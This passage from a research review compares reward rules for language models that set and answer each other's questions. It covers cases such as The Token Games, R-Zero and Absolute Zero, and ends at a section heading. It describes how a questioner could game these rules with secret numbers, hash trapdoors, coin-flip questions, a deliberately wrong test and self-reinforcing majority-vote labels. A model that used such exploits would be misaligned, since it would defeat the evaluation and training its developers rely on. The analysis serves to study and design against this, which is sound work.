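Henniger and Poesia ran the game with 18 models. Each pair met six times, for 918 duels of 14 rounds, and each model wrote 714 puzzles. Opponents solved 55.6 per cent of all the puzzles, and another 28.2 per cent failed on the questioner's own solution. That left about 16 per cent on which the questioner won the round. The models differed enormously:

| Questioner | Questioner won | Opponent solved it | Own answer failed |
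|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4% | 33.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.2% | 52.1% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.3% | 84.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.6% | 36.6% | 51.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 95.0% | 3.2% |
| All 18 models | 16.3% | 55.6% | 28.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 69.5 per cent of the valid puzzles that other models set it, but almost all the puzzles it wrote were too easy. Gemini 3 Flash had the opposite problem and got more than half of its own puzzles wrong.

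In total, the questioners won 2,090 points and gave away 3,621. Ten of the 18 gave away more than they won, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which won 13 and gave away 23. Those ten would have done better to ask something trivial every time. The questioners didn't become more careful as a duel went on, although they could see the earlier rounds. Opponents solved 594 of the 918 puzzles set in the first round and 490 of those set in the last, while the share of failed committed answers rose from 22.5 to 27.7 per cent. These models played from instructions alone. Training on the scores would probably teach them to avoid the penalty, but perhaps by making them too cautious.

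The rule threw out some sound puzzles. DeepSeek V3.2 asked for a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 754,241 when divided by 1,022,117, and committed to 123,456, which is wrong. The puzzle does have a solution, because 1,022,117 is 1,009 × 1,013 and 5 has no factor in common with 1,008 or 1,012, so every remainder comes from exactly one starting number below 1,022,117. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for whole numbers u and v with u² − 61v² = 1 and v above 10¹⁷. It remembered the theory correctly but made an error in a long multiplication, so its committed answer was wrong.

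To find out whether the valid puzzles were fair, Henniger and Poesia had every model try its own puzzles again without the notes it had made while writing them. For 95.0 per cent of the valid puzzles, either the opponent or the questioner found the solution. They take this as evidence that the puzzles opponents failed to solve were hard but not impossible.

The figure includes the 7,141 puzzles that opponents had already solved, so it is less reassuring than it seems. Of the 2,090 puzzles that won a point for the questioner, the questioner could solve 1,611 again, or 77 per cent. Nobody solved the other 480 or so without the notes. The program checked that each of these has a working answer, but the group could include both very hard puzzles and puzzles built around a secret.

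### A softer penalty

*MathDuels* poses problems in ordinary mathematical language, so no program can confirm that the questioner's answer is right. The judge excluded only 11 of the 570 problems, and about 39 per cent of the rest were solved by every player. If the judge decides that a problem is sound but the committed answer is wrong, it corrects the answer and keeps the problem.

Kimi K2.5, for example, asked how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two members that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. It gave 199 as its own answer, but the right answer is 98, which 16 of the 19 models found. In *The Token Games*, Kimi K2.5 would have lost a point for that mistake and the round would have ended, but Xu and colleagues can still use the problem to tell the answerers apart.

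*MathDuels* rates a questioner by the average difficulty of its problems, which it estimates with item response theory, the exam-design method that AdvScore also uses. When the questioner's own committed answer to a problem is wrong, that problem's difficulty is capped at the average difficulty of the problems it got right. For example, if that average is 1,300, a wrongly answered problem rated 1,800 counts as 1,300, and one rated 1,100 still counts as 1,100.

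The cap stops a questioner from raising its rating with problems it can't answer, but it doesn't discourage overreaching the way a lost point does. A questioner with a very hard problem and a shaky answer gets the full 1,800 if the answer is right and its usual average if the answer is wrong. If the judge throws the problem out as ill-posed, it is left out of the calculation. Training a questioner on this rating would therefore encourage it to take such risks. This hardly mattered in the tournament itself, since nobody trained the models on the rating.

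Most of the difficulty came from how the models wrote the problems. Each model wrote a prompt for itself, then a problem, then a harder variant. When Xu and colleagues tested these steps on the four strongest questioners, answerers got 5.1 per cent of the problems wrong when the questioner wrote them in a single step, 9.5 per cent when it wrote its own prompt first, and 25.0 per cent after it made the problems harder. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and a contestant. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 414 of the problems again, it agreed with GPT-5.4 on whether to keep or exclude 97.5 per cent of them. This makes a bias specific to GPT-5.4 unlikely, though both judges could miss the same flaws.

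Setting problems and solving them were partly separate skills. GPT-5.4 was the best at solving, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at setting by a wide margin and finished first overall. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh at solving and last at setting. Gemini 3 Flash, run at low effort, ranked last at solving and eighth at setting.

Still, the same three models took the top three places in both lists, and in *The Token Games* the rank correlation between winning as questioner and winning as answerer was 0.81 (1 would mean identical rankings). When questioners must answer their own questions, strong answerers have an advantage because they can solve harder problems, but the rule doesn't require them to ask harder ones. Grok 4.20 asked for the degree of a number field, which follows from a textbook formula, and every model solved it. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked how many groups of order 2,024 satisfy a condition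 whose implications aren't obvious, and only eight of 19 models worked out how to use it.

### Questions that suit the questioner

A questioner that has to answer its own questions will tend to ask about things it is good at. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) looked for this effect. Six models wrote short Python programs, and every model, including the program's writer, had to choose each program's output from four options. The correct answer was determined by running the program, so the questioner's own attempt only tested whether it could answer the question it had set for others.

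The game lasted 50 rounds, and each model was instructed to write the hardest question it could reliably answer. Each new question also had to differ enough from the questioner's previous ones, as measured by text similarity. This makes it harder to keep exploiting one weakness with small changes, such as adding digits to a multiplication problem.

At the start, three of the models wrote questions that were too easy for themselves and the other three wrote questions they couldn't answer. Most then moved towards a difficulty between the two. Gould and colleagues next looked only at questions on which the questioner had scored above 55 per cent (guessing would score 25 per cent). On these, four of the six models had a larger lead over the others on their own questions than on anyone else's, and a fifth came close. The sixth, Claude Haiku 3.5, had written no questions that it could answer that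 well. Gould and colleagues conclude that models can write questions that favour themselves.

The conclusion is plausible, but the filter would produce much the same pattern without any skill in question-writing. If two equally good models each get a random half of all questions right, and only the questions the first got right are kept, the first scores 100 per cent and the second 50. Consistent with this, the pattern was clearest after filtering.

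For reward design, though, the filter matters as much as the skill, because an own-answer rule is this kind of filter. It keeps the questions the questioner got right, some by luck, and then rewards the questioner for those the opponent happened to get wrong. Asking the questioner to solve each question a second time would remove some of the luck.

A question that favors the questioner can still reveal a real weakness in the answerer. In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly every time, while Claude Sonnet 3.5, which ranked higher overall, never did. Such questions harm rankings more than training, because a model's score then depends on which opponents' specialities it happens to face.

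Another drawback, according to Pratt and colleagues, is that a questioner that has to supply the answer can only test models weaker than itself, which is little use for testing the strongest ones. *SKATE* avoids part of this problem because a program supplies the answer. Gould and colleagues found that questions written by four weaker models were enough to rank two stronger ones, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the order stayed the same when the stronger two also wrote questions. *The Token Games* also uses a program to check answers, but its scoring brings the limit back, because the questioner never earns a point for a puzzle it can't solve.

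### Secrets and trapdoors

The main objection to the rule is that it tests whether the questioner has the answer, not how it got the answer. For example, the questioner can ask, "What number from 1 to 1,000 am I thinking of?" It will always be right and the opponent will fail 999 times in 1,000, so the questioner gains an average of 0.999 points, the same as under the plain rule.

In code, the questioner can hide its number behind a hash. Changing a single character of the input gives an unrelated output, so the answerer learns nothing from a near miss and has to try the candidates one by one. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) deliberately uses hashes to build search tasks that allow no shortcut.

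A trapdoor problem is easy to make and check, but very hard to solve without information the questioner has from making it. In the standard example, the questioner multiplies two large prime numbers and asks for the factors. DeepSeek's failed puzzle was a toy version, and an answerer could find its factors, 1,009 and 1,013, by trying a few hundred divisors. If the primes are several hundred digits long, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method could recover them in a reasonable time.

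The product of two primes determines its factors completely, so they are not private in the way a secret number is. The question has one unambiguous answer. But an answerer that fails it lacks computing time, not knowledge or reasoning, and studying the solution won't help it factor the next product. The questioner can produce new pairs of primes forever without its reward falling.

*The Token Games* gives this objection some support. Hashing appeared in 48.3 per cent of the puzzles GPT-5.4 wrote, and GPT-5.5 relied just as heavily on cryptography. Henniger and Poesia also gave the valid puzzles from all the duels to three models, one of which had played in the tournament. These models solved 94 per cent of the puzzles about manipulating digits, 45 per cent of those involving cryptography, and 36 per cent of those with a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the input. They solved 96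 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's puzzles and only 23 per cent of GPT-5.4's. The two questioners that won most often also relied most on material suited to trapdoors.

Yet most of the models' winning puzzles don't appear to rely on secret information. A model that had hidden a random number could not recover it without its notes, but GPT-5.5 solved 254 of its 273 winning puzzles a second time, and GPT-5.4 solved 332 of its 431. Claude Opus 4.8 solved only 131 of its 205.

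The individual puzzles support this, since they reward knowledge and alertness even when the subject is cryptography. GPT-5.4 beat Grok 4.20 with a factoring trap, six lines of code that in effect required a divisor of a very large number. But the divisor was 2¹²⁷ − 1, one of the most famous large primes, which an answerer could have thought to try. GPT-5.5 hid a password behind a hash that came from a published test example for programmers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised it. When DeepSeek set another encryption puzzle, GPT-5.5 answered 1, which satisfied the code.

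True trapdoors may be scarce because the questioners seem to have worked without running code, judging by their frequent arithmetic mistakes. A model that can't compute a hash has to remember a known one. A code tool would remove that obstacle, but when Xu and colleagues let their questioners run code while writing problems, the error rate among answerers with the same tool barely changed, from 21.1 to 21.8 per cent. So models able to build trapdoors did not readily do so when asked only for hard mathematics. They might do so after long training on a reward that trapdoors satisfy perfectly.

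One remedy is a written rule against such questions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a project that collects questions from human contributors, tells them that a question's complexity "should not arise solely from a computation". That rule would exclude the factoring problem, but someone has to judge why each question is hard, and a program that only runs the committed answer can't make that judgment.

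Another remedy is to hide the questioner's notes before it answers. *ZeroSumEval* (Khan, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) does this in a mathematics game. A program picks a random whole number up to 1,000, and the questioner must write a problem with that answer. The program then removes the number from the questioner's view and asks it to solve its own problem. If it fails, the opponent wins. In one round the number was 439, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the smallest prime above 400 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6 and 5 when divided by 7. Claude solved the problem without the number in view, but Llama 3.1 405B failed after several attempts.

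A secret number now passes about once in 1,000 tries, and a factoring problem fails as soon as the questioner can no longer see its primes, provided they are long enough. Having the program choose the number also fixes a weakness in Henniger and Poesia's repeat test. A model that tends to pick the same "random" password every time can reproduce its own secret by habit, and the repeat test would count the puzzle as fair.

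Questioners rarely succeeded under the stricter rule when Khan and colleagues tested it on 13 models. In the mathematics games, opponents answered wrongly less than 10 per cent of the time. In a second game, the questioner built a restricted Python environment for the opponent to break out of, but had to break out of it first. The models managed this less than 2 per cent of the time. Some of those environments may have been valid challenges that their makers couldn't solve, and the rule discards them along with the impossible ones.

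Newer models would lose far fewer of their wins than older ones. If *The Token Games* had counted a win only when the questioner could solve its own question again without its notes, GPT-5.4 would have won 46 per cent of its rounds as questioner instead of 60, and GPT-5.5 would have won 36 per cent instead of 38.

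## Which rewards favour questions at the edge of the answerer's ability?

A questioner that has to answer its own questions has reason to avoid unsolvable ones, but it can still ask trivial ones. Several training methods give less reward for questions that are too easy or too hard, so the reward is highest when the answerer barely succeeds or narrowly fails. Some of these rewards compare the answerer with another player, while others depend only on how often the answerer's own attempts succeed or agree.

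### Comparing the answerer with another player

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) trains two simulated agents, a questioner called Alice and an answerer called Bob, with rewards based on the time they take. The questioner takes some steps in a small world and stops. The answerer must then either undo those steps or start from the same place and reach the same end state. If the questioner took t_A steps and the answerer took t_B, the questioner earns max(0, t_B − t_A), multiplied by a constant. The answerer loses points in proportion to t_B.

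Each episode has a maximum length, and an answerer that fails is counted as using all the steps left after the questioner's turn. Suppose the maximum is 30. If the questioner sets a four-step task and the answerer takes six steps, the questioner earns 2 points. If the answerer fails that task, the questioner earns 22, which is the 26 remaining steps minus the questioner's four. If the answerer fails a ten-step task, the questioner earns only 10. The reward is therefore highest for the shortest task the answerer can't yet do, and it is zero once the answerer is as quick as the questioner.

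Sukhbaatar and colleagues also analyse the game's equilibrium in a world with a finite number of states and no randomness. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The questioner's reward must then be zero, because a positive reward would mean that the answerer could still complete some task faster. The answerer must also know the quickest route between any two states, since the questioner could otherwise gain a reward by setting a task that uses a route the answerer hadn't learned.

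An experiment tested the idea in a corridor of 25 positions, where the answerer had to walk back to its starting point. A questioner that moved at random helped the answerer at first but later held it back by never setting long trips. A trained questioner began with easy trips and moved on to longer ones.

The questioner shows that a task is possible by doing it, but a task that is quick to do may be slow to undo. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore limit the method to worlds that can be reset or where actions are nearly reversible. Trapdoor problems, such as factoring the product of two large primes, break that condition, so a questioner rewarded for the extra time the answerer takes could keep setting them forever.

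Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, bases the questioner's reward on a comparison of two answerers and leaves out the questioner's own performance. The reward estimates regret, the gap between the best possible score on a task and the answerer's actual score. Because the best possible score is unknown, PAIRED uses a second answerer's best result in its place. Trivial and impossible tasks both earn no reward, and the reward is highest when the second answerer always succeeds and the first always fails. As the first answerer masters simple tasks, the questioner has to find harder ones. Dennis and colleagues show that at an equilibrium, the questioner chooses the tasks on which the first answerer falls furthest short of the best possible play.

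Existing language models of different strengths can serve as the comparison. In the Ask-E environment of Pratt and colleagues, the questioner asks a pair of models four rounds of trial questions and sees a short summary of each reply. It then writes a final maths question and succeeds if exactly one model answers correctly, according to an answer key from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Twenty models formed 190 pairs, and each questioner faced every pair ten times.

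The best questioner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded in 45.1 per cent of sessions, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 37.8 per cent, Qwen 3.5-27B at 37.6, Qwen 3.5-4B at 28.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite at 25.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when one model in the pair was small and the other large. It did worst when both were strong, and its questions for those pairs tended to be too easy. The stronger questioners wrote harder questions for a strong pair than for a weak one, judging by how many a separate model failed. By the same measure, the weaker questioners' two sets differed little or not at all.

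If the two models solve a question with probabilities a and b, the questioner succeeds with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). This reaches 1 when either model always succeeds and the other always fails. The questioner therefore gets credit for questions that suit the weaker model, but it can also succeed more easily with questions that both models answer by coin flip. On those questions, exactly one model matches the key half the time, which is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 45.1 per cent. Rewarding the questioner only when the stronger model is right and the weaker one is wrong would cut the coin-flip rate to a quarter.

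Pratt and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B as a questioner, with pairs of answerers made up only of models no better than itself. It earned 1 point when exactly one model in the pair was right, 0.2 when both were and −0.2 when neither was. The researchers suspect that favouring easy questions over hard ones helped because both models tend to get unclear questions wrong. After 200 steps, the questioner had become slightly better at answering. Its average accuracy rose by about one percentage point on two maths tests and by three on another, and fell by 0.7 on a fourth. The three-point gain was on a test with only 30 questions, so it amounts to about one question.

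### Paying for partial success

Most methods for language models sample several attempts from one answerer instead of using two. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model as both questioner and answerer. The model writes short Python programs and then answers three kinds of question about them: what a program outputs, what input would give a certain output, and what program would fit a set of examples. Running the code checks the answers. The questioner's reward is the share of attempts that fail, or zero if all of them fail.

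Let s be the true solve rate and k the number of attempts. On average, a share 1 − s of the attempts fails, so a reward equal to the share of failures would average 1 − s. The exception lowers this reward from 1 to 0 when all k attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. It changes nothing when all succeed, since the reward would be zero anyway. The questioner's average reward is therefore (1 − s) − (1 − s)ᵏ.

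| True solve rate | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Highest payment | 0.47, at s = 0.37 | 0.65, at s = 0.26 | 0.92, at s = 0.06 |

The solve rate at which the reward peaks depends on the number of attempts. With eight attempts, the most rewarding question is one that the answerer solves about a quarter of the time. With 64 attempts, the reward peaks at a solve rate of 6 per cent, and with even more attempts the rule approaches simply rewarding every wrong answer.

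When the answerer gets only a few attempts, the questioner can earn the same zero for a very hard question as for an impossible one. With eight attempts, a question that the answerer solves 10 per cent of the time goes unsolved 43 per cent of the time, and one that it solves 31 per cent of the time goes unsolved about 5 per cent of the time. With four attempts, a question that it solves half the time goes unsolved one time in 16.

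More attempts would sharpen the distinction only slowly, because an answerer needs about 300 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of getting a one-in-100 question right at least once. More attempts would also increase the reward for guessing games. The secret number from 1 to 4 earns 0.65 against eight attempts, while a secret number from 1 to 16 earns 0.92 against 64.

A question that the answerer never solves earns nothing, however many attempts the answerer makes. Fior's problems would have earned him nothing in January 1535, although they exposed a gap in knowledge. This matters little in this kind of training, which needs an occasional success to reinforce. It matters more in ranking or oversight, where the gaps worth finding may be the ones where every attempt fails.

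PAIRED loses its protection against guessing if the second agent is no better than the first. Suppose both agents solve a question with probability s, and each makes k attempts. At least one of the second agent's attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Subtracting the first agent's average, s, leaves (1 − s) − (1 − s)ᵏ, which is the questioner's average reward in *Absolute Zero*. The true regret is zero, so the whole reward comes from comparing the second agent's best result with the first agent's average.

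*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gives the questioner a reward of 1 if some but not all of the answerer's attempts succeed, and 0 otherwise. If a checker marked the attempts, the average reward would be 1 − sᵏ − (1 − s)ᵏ, where s is the solve rate and k is the number of attempts. This peaks at a solve rate of one half. With the paper's four attempts, the peak is 0.875, and a question with a solve rate of 0.3 or 0.7 still gets about 0.75. The reward therefore strongly discourages questions that are almost always or almost never solved, but varies little among those in between.

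For coding questions, Chen and colleagues applied the rule differently. The questioner writes a problem with five tests and earns the point if the answerer's program passes some but not all of them. This measures how complete one program is, not how often the answerer succeeds. A questioner could exploit it by writing an easy problem with one wrong test, because a correct program would then pass four tests out of five.

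### Paying for disagreement

For arithmetic and algebra, Chen and colleagues had no checker. They also saw no reason to trust the questioner's committed answer over the answerer's, since the same model produced both. They therefore counted an attempt as successful if it matched the answerer's most common answer, a pseudo-label that can be wrong. With four attempts, the questioner earns its point when two or three match that answer.

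*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the same substitute with a smoother formula. The answerer makes ten attempts, and p is the share that gives the most common answer. The questioner earns 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, which is 1 if five attempts agree, 0.6 if three or seven do, and 0 if all ten do. The most common answer always appears at least once, so even ten different answers earn the questioner 0.2.

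Two further rules shape what the questioner asks. One reduces the reward for a question in proportion to the number of closely similar questions in the same batch. The other admits a question to the answerer's training only if between three and seven of the ten attempts agree.

Huang and colleagues justify the 50 per cent target with a formula from earlier research on learning. Under this formula, the distance between the answerer and an ideal answerer is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the chance of a correct answer and β is a setting of the training method. This lower bound is largest at p = 1/2, but at 0.3 or 0.7 it is still 84 per cent of its peak, so the argument favours one half only weakly. The argument also doesn't match the reward formula, which uses the chance of the most common answer instead of the chance of a correct one.

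The difference matters most for confident mistakes. If the answerer makes the same error in all ten attempts, p is 1 and the questioner receives no reward, even though the question may have exposed a knowledge gap. But a question with no right answer can split the attempts and produce a high reward. The table compares each rule's reward for a pure guess between two options with its maximum average reward. For the two rules based on agreement, the maximum assumes that the attempts divide between only two answers.

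| Rule | Highest average payment | Average for a two-way guess |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, with an equally able second agent and eight attempts each | 1, with a better second agent | 0.50 |
| Exactly one of two models right (Pratt and colleagues) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Failure share, eight attempts (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| All or nothing, four attempts (Chen and colleagues) | 0.875 | 0.875 |
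| Half agreement, ten attempts (Huang and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Under the half-agreement rule, a guess among three equally likely options earns even more, 0.87. Only the rules that compare two answerers reward the best genuine question much more than a guess, and they work only if the answerers really differ.

Other researchers have tried to replace the agreement signal. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which trains a model to use tools on images, calls uncertainty "an indirect and often unreliable proxy" for learning to use them. A question that needs no tool may still confuse the answerer. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the questioner for disagreement among several answerers. This brings in more than one point of view, but models can also disagree about random outcomes, such as a coin flip.

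### What the answerers gained

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model specialised in programming. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six maths tests, although every training question was about code. The mean of the coding and maths averages rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written questions. Larger models gained more, with the overall mean rising 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter version and 13.2 for the 14-billion version.

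The questioner's reward had little effect on the overall score. When Zhao and colleagues trained a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model only as the answerer, it scored 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Variety in the questions mattered more. The score fell to 43.3 when the model trained only on questions that ask for a program's output, and to 43.8 when the questioner was no longer shown its earlier questions.

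*CompassPlay*, which tests a reward based on the answerer's learning, repeated the comparison with the coding model. Before training, the model averaged 46.6 on three coding tests. It reached 55.0 when only the answerer's role was trained and 56.9 when the *Absolute Zero* reward was added. On five maths tests, it went from 40.5 to 48.0 without the reward and 47.7 with it. The figures without the reward come from a single run, so the 0.3-point difference is not meaningful, but both experiments suggest that the reward added at most one or two points to gains of seven or more.

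The payment seems to have mattered more in *R-Zero*, at least for one model. The *R-Zero* project page gives these averages on seven maths tests:

| Stage | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.58 | 49.18 |
| Trained on an untrained questioner's questions | 44.36 | 51.87 |
| After round 1 with a trained questioner | 48.06 | 53.39 |
| After round 2 | 48.44 | 53.84 |
| After round 3 | 49.07 | 54.69 |

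With an untrained questioner, the smaller model made just over a quarter of the gain it made with a trained one, and the larger model made about half. The paper's own table has slightly different scores, which put the larger model's share at about two-thirds. Part of the trained questioner's benefit came from the penalty for repetition, without which the smaller model reached only 45.76. Removing the data gate lowered the maths score less, to 47.35, but it also lowered the average on general reasoning tests from 31.15 to 26.69.

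Chen and colleagues reported gains for 3-billion-parameter models on three narrower tests, and their comparisons help to separate the possible causes:

| Training | Three-digit multiplication | Linear equations | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Reward only for the right answer format | 82.6% | 55.3% | not tested |
| Self-play, questioner never trained | 93.4% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
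| Self-play, questioner updated every 5 steps | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |

In algebra, learning to put the answer in the expected format accounts for 11 of the 16 points gained. In multiplication, nearly all of the gain came from practice on questions that an untrained questioner wrote. Training the questioner helped most in coding, but when Chen and colleagues updated it every ten steps instead of every five, the coding score was 32.4 per cent, lower than with no questioner training. These figures are all the best test score from 100 steps of training, averaged over three runs, so they overstate the performance of every trained version.

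### How hard the questions became

Only Huang and colleagues measured directly whether the questions reached the intended difficulty. They took 200 questions that had passed the data gate from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the key. Before training on each set, the answerer it was written for got 48.0, 53.0 and 45.0 per cent right, close to the 50 per cent target. The gate partly explains this, because it admitted only questions on which about half the attempts agreed.

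The questions also became harder for a fixed answerer. The answerer from the end of the first round scored 59.0 per cent on the first set of questions, 53.0 on the second and 47.0 on the third. The original model's scores changed less, rising from 48.0 to 52.5 and then falling to 44.0. Over the same three rounds, the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79 to 63 per cent.

*Absolute Zero* provides only indirect evidence about question difficulty. The answerer's replies grew longer during training, especially when it had to find an input that would produce a given output. Harder questions could explain this, but replies also lengthen when models train on fixed sets of questions.

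Chen and colleagues show arithmetic questions from their runs. The questioner began with 563 + 247 − 189. After 10 steps it asked for 673 − 145 + 98 × 2 ÷ 7, and after 20 steps for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The last question is harder partly because of rounding. Its first term isn't a whole number, so the exact result is about 235.69, but the answerer dropped the fraction and gave 235. Attempts that round differently would give different answers, which would earn the questioner its point.

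The exact position of the peak may not matter much. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists average scores for *Absolute Zero* and *R-Zero* on nine maths and general reasoning tests, using the same three base models. *R-Zero* scored higher on Qwen3-4B (47.9 to 46.9) and Qwen3-8B (53.8 to 52.8), while *Absolute Zero* scored higher on OctoThinker-8B (35.5 to 34.9). The comparison is loose, since *Absolute Zero* trains on code and *R-Zero* on maths, and the *Absolute Zero* scores come from another paper.

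Wei and colleagues argue that the questioner can't learn from difficulty alone what the answerer should practise, because many different questions can expose the same mistake. They kept the *R-Zero* reward but gave the questioner a running list of the answerer's recurring errors, compiled by a separate 4-billion-parameter model. They also dropped questions on which the two most common answers had similar numbers of votes. With these changes, the average score on Qwen3-8B rose from 53.8 to 57.4, almost as much as the 3.8 points *R-Zero* had added to the untrained model.

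## What goes wrong when no one can check the answer?

*Absolute Zero* runs a program to check each answer. *R-Zero* can't do this because its questions are maths problems in ordinary language, so it uses the answerer's most common answer out of ten as a pseudo-label. Huang and colleagues then have the answerer try the question again, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not the pseudo-label is correct.

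Training on pseudo-labels can still improve the answerer. If the answerer gets a problem right in six attempts out of ten, the pseudo-label is right, and training makes an unreliable skill more reliable. But if it makes the same mistake in five attempts and finds the right answer in only three, the mistake becomes the pseudo-label. Attempts that repeat the mistake then earn a point and correct ones earn nothing, so the mistake is more common the next time the answerer votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop in models that train on questions without answers, and reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

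*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on its own majority answers to AIME25, a set of hard competition problems. Nearly all of those answers were wrong. During training, the share of attempts that gave the most common answer rose to almost 100 per cent, while accuracy fell to zero. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) found a similar effect in a model that reads charts. After training on its own majority answers to 250 examples, mostly bar, line and scatter charts, the model gave more consistent answers but did worse on pie charts and logarithmic axes, which it had not practised.

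### Four answers against four

The questioner's reward makes this worse, because *R-Zero* gives the highest reward to questions on which the answerer's attempts split, which is when the vote is least trustworthy. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with eight attempts per question. Suppose the questioner writes, "A drawer holds as many red socks as blue ones. Sam takes one without looking. What colour is it?" The question has no right answer. If four attempts say red and four say blue, the most common answer has a share of one half, and the questioner earns the full reward, 1 − 2|1/2 − 1/2| = 1. It would earn the same reward for a valid problem that the answerer solves four times and gets wrong with the same answer the other four.

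If the answerer is in effect tossing a coin, its answers split evenly 27 per cent of the time, and the sock question earns 0.73 on average.

The data gate does little to stop such a question. Huang and colleagues train only on questions where three to seven of ten attempts agree, and they argue that this also improves quality, since very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or ill-posed. The gate rejects a question that draws ten different answers, but a toss-up between two answers passes 89 per cent of the time. The answerer then learns to say "red" or "blue", whichever happened to lead.

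The training method also gives extra weight to the least reliable labels. It takes the difference between each attempt's reward and the average reward for that question, then divides it by the standard deviation. If a share f of the attempts match the label, each matching attempt gets a weight of √((1 − f)/f), which is 0.65 when seven of ten match and 1.53 when only three do. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore withholds the reward for matching unless one answer clearly leads. This rule is sensible for a fixed set of questions, but a questioner rewarded most for split votes would mostly write questions that the rule leaves without a label.

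### How far the labels drifted

The fall in *R-Zero*'s correct pseudo-labels from 79 to 63 per cent over three rounds rests on GPT-4o's answers as the key. Huang and colleagues repeated the check with Gemini, adding a fourth round and a version in which one model plays both roles:

| Round | Correct labels, separate models | Maths score | Correct labels, one model in both roles | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
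| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

Gemini's figures are 8 to 14 points lower than GPT-4o's, so the exact level is uncertain, but both show a steep fall. Huang and colleagues suspect that the single model does worse because it is overconfident about problems it wrote itself. Even so, every score in the table is above the untrained model's 42.6.

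Wrong labels don't fully explain why the scores eventually dropped. In the third round, Huang and colleagues' two smaller models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, each lost about two points on labels that were 51 and 52 per cent correct. The 4-billion-parameter model gained slightly, although only 49 per cent of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety and amplify its biases. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that in other majority-vote training, too, scores rise at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own labels.

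### Seven combinations of reward and gate

*R-Zero* uses the answerer's votes both to choose questions and to mark answers, so it is hard to tell which use causes the damage. Pu and colleagues separated the two in their game with Python programs, where the answerer predicts a program's output. In the version described earlier, they ran the program to decide which questions entered training and which answers were right. They also removed each of these checks.

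When no one can check the answers, the answerer makes sixteen attempts at a question, and each attempt's reward is the share of the sixteen that give the same answer. If twelve agree, each of the twelve earns 0.75, whether or not they are right. The questioner still earns more when the answerer fails, but the answerer now fails when it doesn't match the answer the questioner committed to, which may be wrong.

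Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations, all with Qwen3-4B-Base. They repeated them in the small artificial language, which they call a DSL (domain-specific language):

| Questioner's reward | Answerer's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | DSL accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
| Checked | Checked | On | 71% | 61% |
| Checked | Unchecked | On | 67% | 63% |
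| Unchecked | Unchecked | On | 67% | 60% |
| Checked | Checked | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Unchecked | Checked | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Checked | Unchecked | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Unchecked | Unchecked | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every run without the gate ended below 1 per cent, far worse than the untrained model. With the gate in place, removing the checks from both rewards lowered performance by only about four points.

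### Two routes to collapse

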